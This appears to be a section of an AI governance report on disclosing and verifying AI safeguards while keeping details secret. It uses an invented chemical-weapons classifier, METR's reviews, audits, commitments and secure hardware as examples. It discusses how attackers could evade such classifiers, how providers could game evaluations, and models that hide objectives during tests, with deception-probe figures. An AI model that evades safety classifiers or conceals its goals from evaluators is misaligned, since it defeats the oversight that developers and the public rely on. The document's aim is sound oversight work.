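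Article 13 of the Industrial Emissions Directive lets companies exchange information on best available techniques without showing their secrets to competitors. Since the 2024 amendment, confidential business information goes only to the Commission and to officials and environmental groups' representatives who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Competitors learn from the published conclusions. This works fairly well where equipment makers are eager to sell the technique to any company that reads about it. F has no such supplier for D's monitor, so an AI register needs a tier that other providers can read.

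The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, is the best model for how long secrecy should last. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send more information within 72 hours. From December 2027, they must also publish information about flaws they have fixed once an update is available, though in justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to install it. The secrecy ends after a specific event instead of on a fixed date, which would also suit many AI safeguards. D could withhold its warning signs until it replaces them, however long that takes.

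### A classifier for weapons requests

Provider G, another invented company, hosts a model that is very good at chemistry. Its classifier blocks requests for help with chemical weapons. A small AI model reads every request and answer and passes the suspicious ones, 4% of the traffic, to a larger model, which decides whether to block them. The small model adds 3% to the computation for each request, and the larger one adds 50% to those it reads. On average the classifier adds 3% + 0.04 × 50%, or 5%. Using the larger model on everything would add 50%.

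In G's tests, the classifier stopped 970 of 1,000 attacks and wrongly refused 30 of 10,000 ordinary chemistry questions. G's chemists wrote a detailed list of substances and production steps to generate the training examples. The larger model blocks any request whose danger score passes a certain level. G knows of two tricks that still get through.

| Part of the method | AI Office | Evaluators | Other providers | Public |
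|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, limits and results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-stage design and the way G made the training examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outline |
| Testing method | Yes | Yes | Yes, with harmless sample questions | Outline |
| Detailed list of substances and steps | By inspection at G | Chemical-weapons specialists, at G | Topic headings | No |
| Blocking level and trained classifier | On request | By testing the running system | No | No |
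| The two unfixed tricks | Yes | Yes | In confidence, if their classifiers may share the weakness | After the repair |

The AI Office has to decide whether a 97% success rate supports G's claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. To do so, it needs the results, the attacks used to obtain them and the known failures. It may have to consult the list of substances, but it does not need to store a copy.

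Evaluators need to attack the running classifier and to know enough about its design to choose their attacks well. At least one of them should be a chemical-weapons specialist who reads the list of substances, because tests built from that list may miss a substance that G's chemists forgot.

F needs the idea of the two stages, the share of traffic that reaches the second, and the procedure for turning a list into training examples. Its own chemists can write the list. F can then apply G's testing method to its own version. If that version stops only 900 of 1,000 attacks, F knows its classifier is worse than G's and can look for the cause.

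If G also handed over the trained classifier, F would save several months. But anyone who stole a copy could try millions of requests against it until one passed, without G seeing the attempts. That risk outweighs the time saved as long as F can train its own classifier.

Members of the public need enough information to judge G's claims and how the safety measure will affect them. A laboratory that sends the model 2,000 chemistry questions a month can estimate from the published results that about six will be wrongly refused. It can also see from the marked gaps that G has withheld a list and a blocking level, and why.

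The withholding periods also end at different times. G would withhold the blocking level until it retrains the classifier, and the tricks until it fixes the weaknesses they exploit. The list has no natural end date, so G should review each year whether publishing it would still be dangerous.

### When the provider cuts too much

G's lawyers might prefer to say that the company "uses advanced machine learning to block weapons requests with a high success rate". That sentence contains no redactions, but it covers only the function, one of the six items in the minimum. F could not start work from it, and the AI Office could not tell whether the classifier was effective.

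In a more plausible version, G would disclose everything except the two-stage design and cite security as its reason for withholding that. The more likely reason is that the two stages cut the added computation from 50% to 5%, which is worth a great deal to G. The security claim isn't absurd, since an attacker who knew the design would learn to write requests that the small model classifies as harmless. But attackers would probably try that anyway, and Anthropic continued to rely on classifiers after publishing the general design of its own in 2025.

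Under the Code, commercial value justifies leaving the design out of the public summary. It would also do so under California's law if the design qualified as a trade secret. Under the memo, it doesn't justify withholding the design from F. G could therefore leave the design out of the first tier of a register but would have to include it in the second.

Companies have claimed too much secrecy before. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that overclaiming secrecy for basic functions can impede the Act's transparency duties for high-risk systems. According to Margoni and King, courts in several member states routinely reject claims covering "all company information". In fining proceedings, the Commission's 2026 regulation lets it ask a company to justify secrecy for each passage and briefly describe what it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.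 A register could use the same default, so that an unexplained redaction would expire after a set period. That would be a workable condition of submission, though someone would still have to judge whether the explanations were fair.

Cutting only the unfavorable details from a disclosure can be worse than cutting much more. If G published the 97% figure but left out the two tricks, readers would think the classifier is stronger than it is. New York prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and a large developer could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. G can disclose that it knows of two unrepaired weaknesses without revealing the tricks.

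### When something leaks

A second tier increases the number of people who know G's design. If four other providers each name six engineers, and each engineer has a 1% chance of accidentally revealing the design, the chance of a leak is about 21%. G should therefore put something in the second tier only if it could tolerate a leak.

Sharing the design could prevent more harm than a leak would cause. Suppose each of the five providers faces 1,000 serious attempts a year to get help with chemical weapons. G's classifier stops 97% of them and lets 30 through, while the other providers' older classifiers stop 90% and let 100 through. If the other four adopted G's design and matched its results, each would stop 70 more attempts a year, or 280 in total. If the design then leaked and every classifier's success rate fell to 96%, ten more attempts would succeed at each provider, or 50 in total. Even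 if a leak were certain, sharing would still prevent a net 230 successful attempts a year.

The blocking level is more sensitive. If attackers knew it, along with the trained classifier's other settings, the success rate at G might fall to 85%, and successful attempts would rise by 120 a year. But G can retrain the classifier. If retraining takes two weeks, about five extra attempts succeed when G notices the leak at once, compared with about 65 when it takes six months to notice. G should therefore plan for early detection, for example by watching for a sudden rise in requests that score just below the blocking level.

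G can also make leaks from the second tier easier to trace by giving each provider a copy with small, harmless differences in wording. G could then tell whose copy a leaked passage came from. This would discourage anyone from forwarding the document, though it wouldn't prevent leaks through careless conversation.

If the list of substances leaked, it could not be replaced, because attackers could use it for as long as the chemistry stays the same. It should not be in the register. A central store of every provider's most dangerous material would be an obvious target for a hostile state, and one break-in would expose everything. The register could instead record that the list exists, who has inspected it and when, while the list stays on a secure computer at G.

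## Checking a measure whose details are withheld

Provider G reports that its classifier stops 97% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons, but it withholds the list of substances behind the classifier. Outsiders then have to decide whether to believe the figure. The memo by Eder and colleagues creates this difficulty because its verifiability test requires that a provider document its methods and that others be able to reproduce its results, while its availability test allows the provider to withhold part of the method.

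### What the Code accepts as reproducible

The two demands conflict only if nobody can reproduce a result without publishing everything behind it, and the Code does not assume this. Appendix 3.1 requires model evaluations to be reproducible. Samwald and colleagues define this in the glossary as the ability to get consistent results from the same data, code, techniques and conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can validate them. The glossary gives three examples of how a provider can show it:

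- successful peer review, or reproduction by independent third parties;
- secure release to the AI Office of "adequate amounts" of evaluation data and code, with documentation of the methods, computing environment and elicitation techniques;
- use of publicly available interfaces, technical standards and tools.

The first two options allow G to keep its list from the public. But G may choose either, so it could send its material to the AI Office without anyone ever repeating the test. Secure release makes a check possible, but the Office still has to carry it out.

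Suppose an independent evaluator repeats the test with 1,000 new attacks of the same kind, and the classifier stops 962 of them instead of 970. Chance typically moves each count by about five, so 962 is consistent with the original result, but 900 would not be. Even identical counts would not make the test good, because both would be misleadingly high if G's attacks were too easy. The Code treats that as a question of validity, which it requires separately.

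The definition covers only model evaluations. That includes G's 97%, because Appendix 3.3 has providers evaluate how well their safeguards work, but not a claim such as "only 20 employees can copy the model's weights", which somebody has to check by inspecting the company.

### A reviewer reads the full text

The simplest check is to show the unredacted document to an outsider, who then tells the public whether the redactions are fair. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, did this in early 2026 for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage risk here means the risk that the model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the process:

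1. On 11 February, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, including its proposed redactions.
2. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points.
3. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March.
4. METR updated its review, and Anthropic checked it for confidential information.
5. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions on 12 March.

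METR asked what kind of material was redacted, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were right, whether the redactions reasonably balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property, though METR found that one of these contained only commercially sensitive information. The fifth was labelled as protecting public safety, and METR would have added "operational security". METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic's interests without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

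A favourable review of this kind does not settle whether the safeguards are available in the memo's sense. Four of the five redactions were made for commercial reasons, and under the memo, commercial advantage does not justify withholding a method. METR also had no reason to ask whether a competitor could build Anthropic's safeguards from the public version, which a reviewer applying the availability test would need to ask.

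The review gives readers some assurance that nothing in the redacted passages would overturn the report's conclusion, but less about information that Anthropic never put in the report. METR received some of this information in private correspondence and did not examine whether Anthropic should have included it. Reading a document also does not confirm the evidence behind it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, describes Anthropic's risk reports as still relying largely on self-reporting.

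A persistent reviewer can still find mistakes. For the first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked for details about how training might have affected the model's written reasoning. Anthropic had called the training pressure on that reasoning negligible, but it investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. However, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation training used, and it managed to interview only one employee to check the company's written answers.

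A small team completed the 2026 review in about a month, so the method needs fairly little time and staff. Its weakness is that the reviewer depends on the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely, and METR hopes to limit that power to redactions in future. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

METR removed the veto from a later pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but other weaknesses remained. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its non-public information. The companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relationships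 with the companies. A series of favourable reviews is weaker evidence if a company with bad results can withdraw without anyone knowing.

A company can also decide when a review is necessary. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic discloses each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. It must obtain an outside review only if a report covers models above a high capability threshold and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic's responsible officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps govern the company) makes that judgement. The trust can also request a review in other cases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

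### Auditors gather their own evidence

An auditor goes further than a reviewer by testing the company's claims directly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts get deep access to non-public information and publish only their conclusions. Financial auditors already work this way. For G's classifier, an audit might run as follows:

1. G and the auditor agree on the claim to be checked, the access the auditor needs and the penalties for leaks.
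2. The auditor works at G's offices or on monitored computers that G supplies. Only the team's chemical-weapons specialist reads the list of substances.
3. The auditor repeats a sample of G's tests, adds attacks of its own and confirms that the classifier it tested is the one customers use.
4. G may correct factual errors in the draft but may not influence the conclusions.
5. The public gets a summary, while G's board and perhaps the regulator get the full report.

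The auditor also needs to keep its attacks secret from G, which could otherwise train its classifier on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the company cannot observe. Appendix 3.5 of the Code similarly bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's tests without express permission.

A deeper audit proves more. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels". Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates are forecasts from January 2026.

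| Level | Length and rough cost | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; obvious gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already in use |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
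| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the auditors' monitoring equipment | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

G's claim seems to need level 2. At level 1 the auditor largely relies on what the company says, so the auditor could confirm that the classifier blocks attacks but might not notice that G had left out its worst results. A million dollars is a lot for a small provider, though probably not for a company that trains models at this scale.

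An audit can also reach a conclusion that is correct for what it examined but doesn't hold for the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. G might sell a few industrial customers a second model with a weaker classifier that the auditor never saw. Or G might change the blocking level a week after the audit because customers complained about refusals. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change.

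Independence is again a weak point, because G would normally choose and pay its auditor, and an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and research into other ways of paying auditors. They also want an auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may do, if a company refuses access without good reason. That would discourage G from using secrecy to avoid inconvenient questions.

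Interviews with staff help an auditor understand a withheld method only if the staff understand it themselves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that AI now writes most new code at leading companies. They know of no audit scheme that makes further development depend on whether the people responsible can explain their work. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and question its creators without letting them use AI during the meeting. If nobody could explain it adequately, development of that piece would stop until somebody could. G might fail such an examination even if its classifier works well, and it would then have trouble explaining the design to another provider.

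### A commitment fixes the evidence in advance

G could also cheat by changing its test after seeing the results. A cryptographic commitment prevents this without revealing the test. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Anyone who has the file can calculate its fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the fingerprint or to find another file with the same one.

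Suppose G wants to use a secret set of 1,000 attacks:

1. On 1 March, G puts the attacks, the scoring rules and a long random number into one file.
2. It calculates the file's fingerprint, which is 64 characters long with the common function SHA-256, and publishes it.
3. In September, G announces that its classifier stopped 970 of the attacks.
4. An evaluator visits G, reads the file and calculates the fingerprint again. If it matches the published one, the file has not changed since March. If G has altered even a comma, it will not match.

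The random number prevents competitors from guessing the result. If G had committed only to a result such as "97.0%", a competitor could have calculated the fingerprints of all 1,001 possible results from 0.0% to 100.0% in less than a second and seen which one matched. With a long random number in the file, there are far too many possibilities to try.

G does not have to reveal the whole file either. It can fingerprint each attack separately, together with its own random number, then keep combining the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, which it publishes. To prove later that a particular attack was in the set, G reveals that attack and ten other fingerprints. An evaluator can then choose 60 attacks at random and inspect only those. If 5% of the full set were too easy to be useful, the sample would include at least one of those attacks about 95% of the time.

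This takes almost no effort, but it proves only that the file existed on 1 March and hasn't changed since. The attacks could still be poor, and G could have invented the score. G could also publish fingerprints for ten different tests and later reveal only the one with the best score. If the classifier stops 95% of attacks overall and each test contains 100 attacks, the best of the ten scores will typically be about 98%. A numbered public register of commitments would expose this selective reporting, because readers could see the nine that G never opened.

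Scientists use a related practice called preregistration, in which they announce their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they see the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits. A provider that can't publish the details can do the same with a commitment. A commitment suits G's blocking level particularly well, because G can reveal the old level once it has retrained the classifier, and everyone can then check what G said about it.

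### Hardware or mathematics vouches for the test

Commitments can't show that G ran the test, but confidential computing can, because the chip signs a statement of which software ran in its sealed area:

1. G and an evaluator agree on a test program, and both inspect its code.
2. G loads its model and classifier in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with its attacks. Neither can read what the other has loaded.
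3. The program calculates a fingerprint of everything loaded, runs the test and releases only the score.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the program, the fingerprints and the score.
5. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the model's fingerprint with the one G committed to earlier.

If the chip is sound, this proves that a stated test on a stated model produced a stated score. The added computation can be small. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical language model requests by less than 7%, with hardly any slowdown for larger models and longer texts.

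Those measurements were made on single chips, but a leading model runs across many, and the data passing between them also needs protection. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider such checks practical for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but judge that existing systems would add prohibitive overhead for models above about 405 billion. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version on H100 chips that kept each side's material hidden from the other, but according to Brundage and colleagues, they tried it only with small systems not in commercial use. The method works for small models but is still emerging for the models to which the Code applies.

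The evaluator also has to trust the chip's maker and everyone who handled the chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that people will be able to circumvent hardware checks until researchers make substantial progress. They have in mind governments determined to break a treaty, so the AI Office could perhaps accept weaker hardware when it checks a company. But their distinction between declared and undeclared activity also matters here, because even a perfect test of the model that G declares reveals nothing about a model it does not declare. Baker and colleagues suggest interviews and whistleblower programmes as further checks, which need no new technology.

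Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the chip. They let someone prove a statement without revealing why it is true. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend, and you want to prove that they differ without saying which is which. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million.

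For AI, the statement to prove is that a model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer to a certain question. G calculates a proof along with the answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's weights. But calculating the proof is slow. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues described a system called zkLLM that took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take about 250 hours, and leading models are far larger. For now, G could use such a proof to spot-check a small classifier but not to verify a full evaluation of its main model.

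### Confirming a weakness and confirming a safeguard

An outside expert's word can be convincing even when the details stay secret. Suppose an AI company finds a mathematical weakness in a widely used encryption method. It shows the details only to a national cybersecurity agency, which confirms that the weakness is real. The public would then have a second opinion from an organisation with the expertise to judge and no product to sell, without the details being released to attackers.

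A safeguard would be harder to confirm than a weakness, because no number of failed attacks proves that G's classifier has no weakness. One successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and a sceptic can ask the finder to break a fresh example without learning the method. For a safeguard to be available, other developers must also be able to build it, which isn't a concern with a weakness. If the same agency confirmed that D's secret monitor works, that would largely meet the memo's verifiability test, but the monitor would remain unavailable because F would still not know how to build one.

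### Claims that no test of behaviour can settle

Seth and Sankarapu argue that some safety claims are beyond the reach of tests and documents, however honest the provider. Regulators increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. The argument against relying on its behaviour is short:

1. A behavioural test records only what a model does during the test.
2. A model that hides an objective during tests can produce the same record as a model that has no such objective.
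3. The record therefore cannot show which kind of model it came from.

If this is right, most of the checks above would not help. A commitment or a secure chip would only guarantee an accurate copy of an inconclusive record. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent people cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the claim. They accept that tests are often adequate to show that a model has a certain ability or to measure bias.

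As a remedy, they propose a voluntary pilot in which a verifier looks inside the model, using secure hardware to reproduce three kinds of evidence. The first comes from a probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a property from the model's internal activity. The second comes from altering parts of the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected. The third comes from comparing the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed.

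In one cited study, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, and someone would have to examine every flagged answer.

The main reply is that regulators do not need certainty. Engineers in aviation and medicine combine many tests into a structured argument, called a safety case, that the chance of failure is low enough, and AI companies could do the same. Seth and Sankarapu answer that aircraft fail in relatively well-understood ways and within limits set by physics, whereas nobody yet knows the comparable limits for advanced AI. A second reply, which they consider the strongest objection to their proposal, is that probes may be just as fragile as tests, because a probe can give consistent results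 without measuring what its designers think it measures. They hope that three independent kinds of evidence will be harder to misread than one. If the pilot fails, they propose that governments ask providers to prove less.

The argument shows that a clean test record is not proof, but it makes a weaker case against treating the record as evidence. Its second premise requires the model to hide its objective in every test, which should be harder the more varied the tests are. Good behaviour outside tests is also evidence. METR was more confident in its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. A model could wait longer than that before acting on a hidden objective, so the lack of incidents makes such an objective less likely but does not rule it out.

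The argument also does not apply to most safeguards. An evaluator can observe whether G's classifier stops an attack and how many accounts D's monitor flags. The problem arises when a provider withholds its method and also claims that its model has no hidden objectives. The AI Office can reasonably ask such a provider to make a narrower claim, for example that named evaluators ran a specified set of tests and found no sign of hidden objectives. Other evaluators can check that claim by repeating the tests.
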